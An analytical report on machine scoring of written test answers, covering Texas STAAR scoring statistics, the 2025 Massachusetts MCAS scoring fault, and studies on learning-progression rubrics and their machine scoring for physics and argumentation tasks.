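The agency also points to the test's redesign. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* explains that students used to write on a general topic, and the lowest score for a readable essay was 2. Students now have to use evidence from a passage, and a readable essay can score zero. This explains why zeros were already common before the state began using the scoring engine. KERA News (2024) reported that 42% of third graders scored zero on written-answer questions in spring 2023.

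Between spring 2023 and spring 2024, zeros rose from 25% to 40% in English I and from 25% to 31% in English II. The redesign can't explain this increase, because the redesigned test was in use both times. The agency attributes the increase to normal variation in the difficulty of questions and notes that overall results were largely stable. The share of students reaching the "Approaches" standard or above fell from 71% to 67% in English I and stayed at 74% in English II. However, those results depend on the whole test, so they don't show whether the right essays got zeros.

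The randomly chosen essays are much better evidence because both human markers and the engine scored them. The table shows the percentage of these essays that the markers and the engine each gave a zero for ideas in spring 2024.

| Test | Human markers | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 27 | 26 |
| Grade 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Grade 5 | 47 | 38 |
| Grade 6 | 33 | 27 |
| Grade 7 | 21 | 20 |
| Grade 8 | 22 | 19 |
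| English I | 32 | 28 |
| English II | 23 | 21 |

The engine gave fewer zeros than people did on every test. If people had scored all these essays, there would probably have been slightly more zeros, so the engine's scoring is unlikely to have caused the spring increase.

However, the table leaves out the automatic zeros, which made up about 12% of English I essays and roughly three in ten of all the zeros on that test. Human markers would have given many of these essays a zero too, since they have their own codes for insufficient or copied writing. The random sample can't show how many, because these essays never went to a person. The comparison also covers only spring 2024, so it can't settle what happened in December 2023.

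### What the rescoring figures can show

Texas schools' requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). In 2026 the agency raised more than 13,300 scores after rescoring. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and human markers 42%.

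Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise in rescoring requests to superintendents hearing about rescoring from each other and from the media, so the rise isn't necessarily a sign that scoring got worse. The success rate fits her explanation. The number of corrections doubled between 2025 and 2026 while requests tripled, so the share of requests that succeeded fell from about 31% to 21%. We would expect such a drop if schools started with their strongest cases and then moved on to more doubtful ones.

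Ordinary disagreement between markers could produce a success rate close to the observed 21%. In the random sample from 2024, the engine's score for ideas differed from the final human score on about 46% of essays, usually by one point out of six. The two sets of scores had almost the same average, so the human score must have been higher in roughly half of those cases. Rescoring randomly chosen machine-scored essays would therefore have raised the ideas score for about 23% of them and lowered it for about as many.

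Human scores are not much more consistent. Two human readers scoring the same essays for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 3, disagreed on about 36% of them. A new reader would often raise a human score too, even if the first reader had done nothing unusual.

This is only a rough benchmark. The requests include short answers, on which markers agree more often, and schools presumably picked answers that looked underscored, which should raise the success rate. Still, the 21% figure is weak evidence of a fault in the engine and better evidence that a single essay score is imprecise, which matters a lot to a school one point short of a B.

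If human markers scored about 28% of answers in 2026, as they did in 2024, the split between 58% and 42% means that an answer first scored by a person was nearly twice as likely to have its score raised as one first scored by the engine. This doesn't show that people are worse markers, because Texas sends them the answers that are hardest to score.

The split also does not show how often challenges to each kind of score succeed, because that depends on how many requests concerned each kind. If 80% of the 64,489 requests were about machine scores, about 15% of those challenges succeeded, compared with 43% of challenges to human scores. If the requests were evenly divided, the figures would be 24% and 17%, and the engine would look worse than the human scorers.

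Neither calculation would give the engine's error rate, because schools choose which answers to contest. They have no reason to contest a score that is too high, and they may be more selective when money is short, since they pay a fee if a request is unsuccessful. The changes affected less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests, but this isn't an error rate either, because schools left the vast majority of answers unchallenged.

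Random double scoring avoids these problems because testers can count errors in both directions and compare the engine with human markers on the same answers. Texas already does most of this with its 10% sample. A spring 2026 version of the 2024 report would provide far more information about the engine than the rescoring figures do.

The sample would be more useful if it included the automatic zeros. If experts read 1,000 of them and found 20 that deserved points, that would suggest about 6,400 wrong zeros among the 320,000. It would also help to have experts decide whether the engine or the marker was right when their scores differ, since the present comparison counts every disagreement against the engine.

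The agency also uses the random sample to check for bias. In 2024 it compared human and machine scores for boys, girls, Black, Latino and white students, poorer students and English learners. The average differences were close to zero for every group. On one of the eight two-point questions, the machine's agreement with human scorers fell slightly further below the agreement between human scorers than the agency's limit allows, for boys and for English learners. The results are reassuring, but this comparison would not detect an engine that gives lower scores to unusual wording if students who write that way are spread across all the groups.

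### The case for the engine

The agency's spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. With about 3.2 million students taking the reading tests, the added cost would be around $5 or $6 per student. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, when people scored everything, and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year.

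The agency requires the engine to agree with human markers about as often as they agree with each other. In the random sample of short answers, the engine did slightly better, with 87% exact agreement against 85%. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because the agency compared it with final scores, some of which an expert had corrected, but compared human markers with each other before any correction. For essays, the quadratic weighted kappa between the engine and human markers was between 0.81 and 0.92, well above the agency's minimum of 0.70, though a kappa that high is possible even with frequent small disagreements.

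The engine is probably about as reliable as the people it replaces, and it costs considerably less. Having a person read every answer would cost $5 per student, and the gain in accuracy might be small if that person scored quickly and used the same rubric. Spending part of that money on checking automatic zeros and borderline scores seems like a better use of it.

Texas legislators passed a law in 2025, House Bill 8, to replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from the 2027–28 school year. If those tests keep written answers, the need for quick results three times a year will strengthen the case for machine scoring.

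### The faulty essay scores in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses machine scoring for a smaller part of its state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), than Texas does. It ran trials first. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that an engine had rescored close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests after the state had reported the official results. By 2024, the state was scoring English essays with a combination of computers and people, and all other written answers with people alone (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, 2024).

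In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays and found that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

The state education department later said that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong scores, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). It blamed a "temporary technical issue" and said the problem was resolved in early August. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and made sure the affected essays were rescored. Score distributions in randomly selected batches were also checked.

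The department also said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That doesn't match the total of 1,400 essays, which works out to nearly ten per district. The total is more useful for most purposes, but the mismatch makes it hard to know how concentrated the errors were.

The errors came to light because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. The state also has people rescore 10% of the machine-scored essays, but this check did not catch the fault first. If the 10% were a random sample, about 140 of its 75,000 essays would have had faulty scores. Even if all 140 scores were badly wrong, they would have lowered the overall agreement rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. To catch a fault like this, somebody has to look at individual large disagreements, such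 as a zero from the engine and a six from a person.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would help, but following up every large disagreement in the existing sample might help more. Texas's confidence rule could also miss such a software fault if the engine gave wrong scores with high confidence.

### Can anyone find out why an answer got its score?

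In Texas, how easily a teacher can check a score depends on how it was produced. An automatic zero has a simple cause, such as an essay of fewer than nine words, and a teacher who knew which rule had applied could check it in seconds. After the December 2023 round, the Texas Education Agency told districts how many of their zeros were blank answers, how many were unscorable under its rules, and how many were essays that had been scored zero. District staff could make an appointment to view the last group. But in the letter announcing the arrangement, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the agency ruled out questions about scoring or the rubric at these appointments because it might reuse the test questions.

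Teachers get more information after the spring tests. The agency publishes the questions and scoring guides, which contain real student answers at each score and notes explaining them. A teacher can compare a student's essay with these examples to judge whether the score looks right and decide whether to request a rescore, but the notes explain only why other students got their scores.

The essay rubric gives one score for ideas, which covers whether the essay has a clear central idea, whether the evidence supports it and whether the essay is well organised. As is usual with holistic scores, a student who gets one point out of three can't tell from the score which of these was the problem.

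In Massachusetts, the Lowell teacher could tell the scores were wrong by reading the essays, but the state publicly attributed the errors to a "technical issue" without explaining what went wrong in the software or why it affected those essays. The size of one error also helped the teacher's case. A teacher who thinks an essay deserved a five instead of a four has a much weaker case, because two trained markers could easily disagree by one point.

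## Building scoring categories from a learning progression: the charged carts task

The Texas essay rubric gives a single score for ideas. Kaldaras, Yoshida and Haudek (2022), in *Rubric development for AI-enabled scoring*, instead broke the overall score for a physics question into seven yes-or-no judgements based on a learning progression, and trained a machine to make each one. The question was for American ninth graders, who are about 14 or 15.

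A picture shows two wooden carts, each carrying a negatively charged metal sheet. Wedges hold the carts in place. Students use ideas about forces and energy to predict which way the carts will move once the wedges are removed and when they will stop.

A full answer draws on two pieces of physics. One is Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges:

F = k × q₁ × q₂ ÷ r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. Like charges repel, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Students only need to know that the force weakens with distance. The other idea is energy. Two like charges close together store potential energy. As the carts move apart, this potential energy turns into kinetic energy, the energy of motion. Friction gradually transfers that energy to the surroundings as heat.

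### From the progression to the categories

Kaldaras had developed and tested the progression in earlier work. For the carts, its four levels amount to the following.

| Level | What the student does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no causal explanation |
| 1 | Explains why the carts move apart, but not when and why they stop |
| 2 | Also explains when and why they stop, using either Coulomb's law or energy |
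| 3 | Explains this using both |

The researchers had used evidence-centred design to write the question. They started from the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS), American school standards under which students should combine scientific ideas with practices such as explaining and general concepts such as cause and effect. The claim to be assessed was that students can use the relationship between electric force and potential energy to explain what happens when the distance between two charged objects changes. They then listed the evidence that would support this claim, wrote the question and a holistic rubric, and read about 200 trial answers to check that the question drew out the intended ideas.

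They turned the holistic rubric into separate categories in four steps:

1. They split the levels into ideas and matched each idea to the evidence list. They defined categories by ideas instead of particular words, and kept cause and effect together in the categories that cover explanations.
2. They added categories that were not explanations but were needed to tell the levels apart, such as a bare prediction or a sign of mistakes.
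3. Two experts, one in assessment and one in machine scoring, checked that the categories matched the evidence and were a suitable size for a machine to learn.
4. The researchers listed which combinations of categories make up each level and tried them on a handful of real answers.

| Category | The answer is "yes" if the student | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts that the carts move apart | Objects with the same charge move apart |
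| 2 | Explains this by saying that like charges repel | Objects with the same charge move apart |
| 3 | Predicts when the carts stop, or that they slow down | Repulsion weakens with distance |
| 4 | Explains the stopping with Coulomb's law | Repulsion weakens with distance |
| 5 | Explains the stopping with energy | Energy changes form, and systems move towards lower potential energy |
| 6 | Links force and energy in one explanation | Potential energy is higher when like charges are closer |
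| 7 | Mentions force or energy without a usable explanation, or makes too many mistakes | None |

### Scoring one answer

Suppose a student writes: "They roll apart because both sheets are negative and negatives push each other away. The push gets weaker as they get further apart, so they stop when it's too weak to move them. They also stop because their potential energy turned into kinetic energy and that all went into the surroundings."

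The first sentence meets categories 1 and 2, which alone would put the answer at level 1. The second meets categories 3 and 4, which raises the answer to level 2. The third meets category 5, and the combination of categories 1 to 5 is on the list for level 3. Category 6 is a "no" because the student never connects the weakening push with the falling potential energy. Category 7 is also a "no".

Seven yes-or-no categories allow 128 combinations. The researchers listed 31 of them and assigned all the others to level 0. If a marker also said "yes" to category 7 for the answer above, the answer would oddly fall from level 3 to level 0, because the new combination is not on the list. The machine scores each category separately, so it could produce this combination even if human markers never did.

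### How well people and the machine agreed

Two trained people scored 1,252 answers. Their kappas ranged from 0.82 for category 7 to 0.97 for category 6, so the categories were clear enough for them to apply consistently. New markers would probably agree less, because the pair discussed the categories they disagreed on, revised the rubric where necessary and scored the answers again.

The researchers also checked whether the combined categories reproduced the original levels. Kaldaras scored 200 answers with the holistic rubric, and 198 of them (99%) received the same level as they did from the combined categories. In one of the two mismatches, the student had added "And when they lose KE" at the end, and the category scores did not reflect this reference to kinetic energy. The match shows that splitting the rubric lost very little of what it measured. It is weaker evidence that the levels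 are right, because Kaldaras had helped write the holistic rubric and was one of the two people who scored the categories.

The machine was much less consistent. It counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each answer and combined the predictions of eight algorithms to judge each category. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published counts and accuracy figures.

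| Category | Answers with the idea, according to people | Kappa, human and human | Kappa, human and machine | Share of those answers the machine found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move apart | 1,067 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 98% |
| 2. Like charges repel | 652 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 93% |
| 3. When they stop | 661 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 96% |
| 4. Coulomb's law | 387 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 74% |
| 5. Energy | 68 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 13% |
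| 6. Both linked | 37 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 7. Mistakes or vagueness | 323 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 38% |

Categories 5 and 6 have class imbalance, meaning that one of the two possible scores is far more common than the other. For category 6, a program that marked every answer "no" would be right on 1,215 of 1,252 answers, or 97.0%. The trained model was right on 97.2%. It marked two answers "yes", both correctly, and missed the other 35 that expressed the idea. An algorithm that minimizes errors gains little accuracy by detecting such a rare idea, and 37 examples don't cover many of the ways a student might express it. Students who express it also use much the same words as students who mention energy and force without connecting them.

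Accuracy hides this failure, and so can the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the machine's "yes" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds). The published F1 for category 6 is 0.986, where 1 is perfect, but this matches the counts only if F1 is calculated for answers *without* the idea. For answers with the idea, F1 is about 0.10.

Level 3 requires either category 6 or both categories 4 and 5. The machine assigned category 5 to only 18 answers and category 6 to only two, so it could have placed at most 20 answers at level 3. Its mistakes would fall mainly on the students with the most advanced explanations, so these errors would not even out over a longer test.

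Rarity doesn't fully explain the low agreement, since category 7 had nearly as many examples as category 4 but a much lower kappa. Kaldaras, Yoshida and Haudek attribute this to category 7's definition, which covered everything from wrong answers to vague phrases such as carts that "no longer sense each other". They suggest splitting the category into specific mistakes, but note that each new category might then have too few examples.

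### Can synthetic answers make up for rare ones?

A later version of the rubric did split category 7. Djagba, Haudek and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models*, used 1,466 answers to the carts question and 11 categories, five of them for specific mistakes or incomplete ideas. The new category 7, for example, covers students who call the force magnetic, and category 9 covers those who misread Coulomb's law, for instance by claiming that like charges attract. Djagba and colleagues replaced the word counts with SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific text, and trained it further on the students' answers. They then compared four ways of adding examples of rare ideas:

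- SMOTE, a resampling method, represents answers as lists of numbers. It takes a rare answer and a similar one and creates a new point at random somewhere between them.
- GPT wrote new answers modelled on real ones. For category 6 it supplied 150.
- ALP rearranges the grammatical parts of real answers and swaps in synonyms.
- EASE cuts real answers into sentences or fragments and uses a trained model to label them. It added more than 1,000 examples to most of the rare categories.

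The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the four rare categories on which the researchers compared all the methods.

| Category | No added examples | SMOTE | GPT | ALP | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Energy | 69 | 67 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| 6. Both linked | 50 | 33 | 91 | 75 | 100 |
| 7. Calls the force magnetic | 93 | 97 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| 9. Misreads Coulomb's law | 0 | 24 | 67 | 91 | 99 |

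Djagba and colleagues conclude that adding text works far better than resampling. However, their best results are almost certainly too good, because the test data seem to have included synthetic answers. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which is about 293 real answers. One mistake in 293 would lower accuracy to 99.7%, yet they report 99.89% for EASE on category 5. That accuracy would require a test set about three times as large, and synthetic answers are the only plausible source of the additional answers. A model trained on one fragment of a student's answer and tested on another can do very well without being able to score a new student's answer.

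A different risk with GPT's answers is that the scoring model might learn to recognise GPT's style instead of the physics if most of the "yes" examples for category 6 come from GPT. ALP's answers are sometimes garbled, and one begins "When the kine are plated the strength will stop moving". Djagba and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic answers need more validity work, including expert checks that they still express the intended idea.

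The results without added examples are more believable. The reported percentages imply that SciBERT found 9 of the 11 energy answers (category 5) in the test set, whereas the 2022 machine found 13% of such answers. SciBERT found one of the three category 6 answers. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, but a better language model seems to help with at least one rare idea.

More real answers would help too. Some of the 2022 answers came from a test that students took before the unit on energy, which probably helps explain why few of them mentioned energy. Collecting answers from students who have finished that unit seems safer than generating hundreds of synthetic ones from a few originals.

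### Scoring drawings as well as writing

Kaldaras and other researchers had extended the approach to drawings by 2024. *Learning Progression-Guided AI Evaluation of Scientific Models Integrating Writing and Drawing*, by Kaldaras, Li and colleagues, later combined drawing with writing in a task about an electroscope, a device with a metal ball on top and two foil leaves hanging from a hook below. When a charged rod touches the ball, charge spreads to the leaves and they push each other apart. Students see two scenarios, A and B, with the leaves further apart in B. They explain the difference with a drawn model and in writing.

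Ten of the 13 drawing categories cover what a good model should contain. For each scenario, the student should show charge on the rod, the ball, the hook and the leaves, and a repulsive force between the leaves. The charges and the force should be greater in scenario B. The other three categories cover mistakes, such as drawing the same amount of charge in both scenarios. Another eight categories cover the writing.

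People scored 1,211 responses, and the researchers trained an image-recognition network on 884 of the drawings and tested it on the other 327. Test accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.97. F1 was between 0.71 and 0.94 for the ten components but only 0.56, 0.68 and 0.76 for the three mistakes. Rarity again explains only part of this difference. Charge on the hook in scenario B and the mistake of drawing both kinds of charge each appeared in 8.9% of drawings, but their F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.56. Students can draw both kinds of charge in many different places, which gives the network a less consistent pattern to learn.

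The results for the drawings are another reason to be cautious about synthetic data. The researchers used SMOTE here, and the network's F1 for the mistake of drawing both kinds of charge fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.56 on the separate test set.

The written part was similar, with accuracy above 90% in every category but F1 ranging from 0.38 (stating that charge transfers from the rod) to 0.89 (comparing the strength of the forces).

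A student's score can also reflect the ability to draw many artistic elements instead of modelling, which Kaldaras, Li and colleagues warn against in *Developing Rubrics for AI Scoring of NGSS Learning Progression-Based Scientific Models*. The task reduces this risk by supplying a picture of the rod and electroscope, so students only have to add charges and arrows. The rubric also accepts arrows in place of some of the charges.

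But the rules for the levels reintroduce some of the risk. To reach the top level for this task, a drawing needs at least eight of the ten components and none of the mistakes. A student who includes everything except the charge on the ball and hook in both scenarios has only six components and gets the level below. Some of these students have a gap in their understanding of how charge travels, but others understand the physics and just draw less, so their lower level reflects construct-irrelevant variance.

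### Is the progression right?

One sample response to the electroscope task reached level 2 for its drawing but only level 1 for its writing. The two scores are useful for deciding what to teach that student, but they leave it unclear which level the student is at.

Critics of learning progressions think this question often has no good answer. Sikorski and Hammer (2010), in *A critique of how learning progressions research conceptualizes sophistication and progress*, reject the assumption that students' progress can be described as a sequence of levels. They also dispute that an idea is more sophisticated just because it is closer to the textbook. Alonzo and Elby (2019), in *Beyond Empirical Adequacy*, argue that progressions fit the evidence poorly because they assume that students' thinking is coherent, like a theory. A student might reason well about force when the question shows two carts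 but badly when it shows a balloon on a wall, so a single level would describe neither performance.

The middle levels are the hardest to defend. *Learning Progressions*, a guide for biology teachers, explains that progressions describe paths students are likely to follow but need not, and that learning doesn't have to be linear. Level 2 of the carts progression partly allows for this, since students can reach it through either force or energy. But students who take different routes then get the same level even though they need to learn different things.

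If the theory behind a rubric is wrong or incomplete, its categories will be too. The carts rubric has an example of this that its designers don't discuss. In one of their sample answers for level 2, the carts stop because "there is no force causing them to move". This is a well-known misconception, because a moving object with no force on it keeps moving, and friction stops the carts. The answer still earned categories 1 to 4 and no mark for mistakes, because the progression is about electrical interactions and the rubric has no category for this error. A student who wrote that like charges push the carts apart and friction eventually stops them would probably get only level 1. A machine that agreed perfectly with the human markers would reproduce both results.

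Kaldaras, Haudek and Krajcik (2024), in *Employing automatic analysis tools aligned to learning progressions to assess knowledge application*, accept that progressions are hypotheses. They claim only that understanding can develop through the levels with carefully designed teaching, not that students pass through them naturally. They propose testing each progression against students' responses, revising it and testing it again, and they expect AI to speed this up by scoring many more written answers. They also argue that without a progression, it is hard to interpret a student's progress and hard for a teacher to know what to do next.

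This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the testing. The earlier studies supported the progression for electrical interactions but did not include the carts question. Even if energy explanations turn out to be rarer and harder than force explanations, that may be partly because this curriculum teaches energy second. Following individual students over time, ideally in classes that teach the two topics in different orders, would provide better evidence.

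Alonzo, Wooten and Christensen (2022) offer a more modest defence of progressions in *Learning Progressions as a Simplified Model*, treating the levels as a simplification that is useful for designing standards and curricula. On that view, the seven verdicts are safer to rely on than the level they are combined into. If researchers later reject the levels, they can recombine the same verdicts without rereading any answers. They would have to reread the answers to score an idea that never had a category, such as friction.

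### What splitting an answer can lose

Kaldaras, Yoshida and Haudek recognise that splitting an answer into separate categories can oversimplify integrated ideas. This matters at the top level of the progression, where students must integrate force and energy, not just mention both. The researchers tried to prevent oversimplification by building causal explanations into categories 4 and 5 and by adding category 6 for explanations that link force and energy.

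However, a student can reach level 3 without category 6. The invented answer above did so by giving one explanation based on force and another based on energy, without connecting them. The 99% agreement with the holistic rubric can't reveal this problem, because that rubric also gives level 3 to any correct answer that uses both ideas. Requiring category 6 for level 3 would fit the progression better, but every level 3 score would then depend on the category in which the researchers' machine found 2 answers out of 37.

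## Tracing machine errors in scores for scientific argumentation

Scoring the carts question in separate categories made it easy to see that the machine was missing explanations based on energy. In *Validation of automated scoring for learning progression-aligned Next Generation Science Standards*, Kaldaras and Haudek (2022) applied the same idea to a test of scientific argumentation, the skill of supporting a claim about the natural world and judging other people's claims. Earlier work had shown that machine and human scores on this test agreed well, and Kaldaras and Haudek wanted to know why they differed on some answers.

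### The traceability argument

The reason to expect categories to help can be set out in steps.

1. A learning progression divides a skill into elements, and each scoring category stands for one element.
2. Trained people can judge reliably whether an answer contains each element.
3. The machine gives each category its own score.
4. Fixed rules turn the category scores into a total, and nothing else affects it.
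5. So a person can follow a wrong total back to an element that the machine misjudged, a rule that combines the elements badly, or a question that doesn't draw them out clearly.

If people and the machine use the same rules to combine category scores and their totals differ, at least one category score must differ too. This is true of any set of categories, however arbitrary. The theory of learning gives the error a meaning once somebody has found it. "The machine misses criticism of the other side's argument" is more useful to a teacher than "the machine gets category 6 wrong".

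Faulty rules are harder to find because they distort human and machine totals in the same way. Comparing the totals does not reveal the fault, so a reviewer needs other evidence.

*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) makes traceability one of four requirements for interpretable scoring. It defines a traceable engine as one that works through separate, well-defined steps. Another requirement is that a person could take over any of those steps. Lists of influential words don't qualify, because nobody could redo the scoring from them. Explanations written by a language model don't qualify either, because they may not reflect how it reached the score.

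Kim and colleagues also built an engine to show that these requirements are practical. A language model lists up to 15 statements that students make in answer to a question, then checks each new answer for those statements. The score is a weighted sum of the results. On ten questions answered by American schoolchildren, the engine's quadratic weighted kappa with human scores averaged 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best opaque model. This seems a small loss of agreement in exchange for scoring that can be checked. The statements come from students' answers rather than a learning progression, so the engine is traceable without relying on the first premise.

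### Two machines trained on the same answers

Kaldaras and Haudek used answers from 932 students in grades 5 to 8, more than half of them in grade 8. The test had 19 questions about gases, bacteria growing and sugar dissolving in water, though not every student answered all of them. The questions followed a progression developed by Jonathan Osborne and colleagues, which divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it and a warrant, the reasoning that connects the two.

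| Level | What the student can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Identify or make a claim and identify or give evidence |
| 1 | Link the claim to the evidence with a warrant, making a complete argument |
| 2 | Critique arguments and compare two of them, explaining why one is stronger |

Some evidence supports this order, though it comes from the progression's own developers. Slides published by WestEd (2016), an American education research organisation, give the average difficulty of argumentation questions as −1.39 at level 0, 0.46 at level 1 and 1.10 at level 2, where higher numbers mean harder questions. The ranges overlapped, and the hardest level 0 question (0.31) was much harder than the easiest level 1 question (−0.62). So questions at higher levels are harder on average, but the level of a single question is an unreliable guide to how hard students will find it.

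Human markers judged each answer category by category and never gave it an overall mark. The researchers then combined the category scores into a total, whose maximum ranged from 1 to 3 depending on the question.

They trained two machines for each question. One was trained to predict each category score separately, and the researchers combined its scores using the same rules as for the human scores. The other was trained to predict the total directly. Both used the kind of classifier that scored the carts answers, which counts words and combines eight algorithms. Any difference between the category-trained and total-trained machines should therefore come mainly from the scores used to train them.

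### Four questions that failed the checks

Kaldaras and Haudek first used statistics to find the questions with the most serious disagreements, because reading every misscored answer to 19 questions would have taken a long time. They started with the percentage of answers on which each machine matched the human total and a rank correlation, which measures whether two scorers put students in the same order.

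They then ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores depend on who or what does the scoring. The averages did depend on the scorer, so the researchers looked for questions on which two scorers' averages clearly differed, given the margins of error.

The last check was a factor analysis, which estimates an underlying ability from the pattern of a student's scores on all the questions. It required complete data, so it included only 243 students. Kaldaras and Haudek ran the analysis once with the human scores and once with each machine's scores, and each time a single ability accounted for the scores well. The analysis also gives thresholds, such as the level of ability at which a student's score moves from 1 to 2. If a machine's threshold is higher than the human one, students have to argue better to get the same score from the machine.

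One sugar question and three gas questions stood out on all three checks. The problem with the gas questions came from the total-trained machine, which scored lower than both the people and the category-trained machine. On the sugar question, both machines scored lower than people did.

The thresholds also differed on four other questions, which the researchers did not pursue. That seems reasonable, because they used margins of only one standard error in each direction, and a few thresholds could differ by that much by chance. But nobody read the misscored answers to the other 15 questions, and two of the three checks are poor at detecting errors that cancel out, such as when a machine overscores one group of students and underscores another by the same amount.

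### The sugar question

In the sugar question, two fictional students argue about why sugar seems to disappear in water. Laura thinks a chemical reaction made some of it evaporate. Mary thinks all of it is still there, in pieces too small to see, because the glass weighs the same as before. Students have to explain which argument is stronger and why the other is weaker.

The markers looked for a claim, reasoning that supported it and a critique of the other argument. The rubric had a category for each of several acceptable claims. Another category, "vague claim", seems to have covered answers that didn't make clear whose argument was better.

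Suppose a student writes, "One of them is right because the sugar is still in there in tiny bits." A human marker would record a vague claim and one piece of reasoning, for a total of 1. The machine often recorded a definite claim instead, which earns a 2 with the same reasoning. Of the answers that should have scored 1 but where the machine got at least one category wrong, about 38% got too high a total, always because the machine had recorded a vague claim as definite. A reviewer who saw only the human and machine totals might have guessed that the machine was overrating the reasoning.

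The study also found a fault in the rubric. A vague claim earned a 1 with either reasoning or a critique, and a 2 with both. Very few answers got a 1. The thresholds for 1 and 2 were almost the same, so a student able enough to get a 1 was nearly able enough to get a 2. This was true even when the thresholds came from human scores alone, so the machine could not have caused it.

Kaldaras and Haudek suggest giving a 2 in both cases. This would probably also stop the vague-claim error from affecting the total, because vague and definite claims with the same reasoning would earn the same score. But human-machine agreement would rise without the machine getting any better at recognising a vague claim. The thresholds also can't determine whether a student who never says which argument is stronger should get the same score as one who does, because that depends on what the test is meant to measure.

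Among the stronger answers that the machine misscored, about 43% of those that deserved a 2 and 67% of those that deserved a 3 got too low a total, mostly because the machine missed reasoning or a critique that people had found. This explains how the machine could score some weak answers too high and still give lower scores than people overall.

### The gas question

The first of the three gas questions describes gas particles entering a chamber with a sensor. Two fictional students argue about what the particles did, and their teacher then gives them more information. Test-takers explain how one of the two students could use this information. The rubric covers evidence, two ideas about particles, and model-based reasoning, which here means recognizing that the gas in the chamber behaves like the air in a balloon.

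One of the particle ideas is that particles move around in different directions. A student wrote: "Particles is all around the container like balloon and makes the balloon bigger." Human markers gave no credit for the idea because the student didn't mention motion. The machine gave credit, apparently because the answer's wording resembled that of answers that had received credit.

Another student wrote that a balloon "grows bigger in all directions" when you blow air into it, and asked why that wouldn't be the same "for this case". The machine credited this answer with the same particle idea, although the answer doesn't mention particles. Kaldaras and Haudek think the phrase "in all directions" was probably common in the training answers that earned credit. The machine also gave no credit for the comparison between the balloon and the chamber, which human scorers recognised and credited as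 model-based reasoning. Seeing the comparison requires working out that "this case" means the chamber, and counting words doesn't help with that.

Many category errors did not change the total score. About two-thirds of the answers that deserved a 0 and had a category error still got a 0. A total of 1 requires both particle ideas, so wrongly crediting one of them often leaves a 0 unchanged. The top score requires both particle ideas and the balloon comparison, so missing a single idea lowers it.

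The later gas questions require more demanding arguments. On one, machine scoring was weakest on reasoning about where particles are and how they move. On the other, it was also weak at detecting students' statements that the evidence was insufficient. It could also miss evidence that a student gave for one character's argument without naming the character.

### What the shares of misscores mean

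The table shows which elements accounted for most of the category-trained machine's errors on the two questions above.

| Question | Human total | Most misscored elements | Share of misscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 0 | Claims | 76% |
| Sugar | 1 | Claims | 80% |
| Sugar | 2 | Reasoning or critique | 68% |
| Sugar | 3 | Reasoning or critique | 70% |
| Gas | 0 | Ideas about particles | 66% |
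| Gas | 1 | Ideas about particles | 54% |
| Gas | 2 | Model-based reasoning | 77% |

Kaldaras and Haudek conclude that the machine struggled with elements that need interpretation and with those from the higher levels of the progression. The examples support the first conclusion well, but the shares are weaker evidence for the second. Answers that deserve a 3 contain much more reasoning for the machine to miss than answers that deserve a 0, so errors would tend to shift from claims to reasoning as totals rise, even if the machine recognised both equally well. The sugar rubric also has several categories for claims, which gives the machine more chances to get a claim wrong. A better measure would be how often the machine finds each element when it is present, as calculated for the carts question.

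Other studies of the same progression do suggest that harder elements are more difficult for machines to score. Haudek and Zhai (2024), in *Examining the Effect of Assessment Construct Characteristics on Machine Learning Scoring*, trained a separate machine on 361 answers for each of 17 argumentation tasks. Kappa between machine and human scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, averaged 0.60, and was lower for tasks that required more complex or more varied arguments. Every training set was the same size, so the total number of answers can't explain the difference.

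A shortage of good answers could still explain the errors. *Using Automated Analysis to Assess Middle School Students' Competence with Scientific Argumentation* (Wilson, Haudek and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the same test, attributes the slightly weaker results on harder questions largely to the complicated language of high-level answers and the small number of them available for training. Tracing an error to "critique" doesn't show which of these caused it. If examples are too rare, collecting more should help, but if the machine can't follow complicated sentences, developers probably need a different machine.

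### Would totals alone have been enough?

Kaldaras and Haudek also tried to explain the errors of the machine trained on total scores, which produced no category scores to inspect. They grouped answers by human and machine total, such as all those that people scored 2 and the machine scored 1, and searched for phrases typical of each group. Some phrases were statistically associated with a group, but none was common enough to explain the errors.

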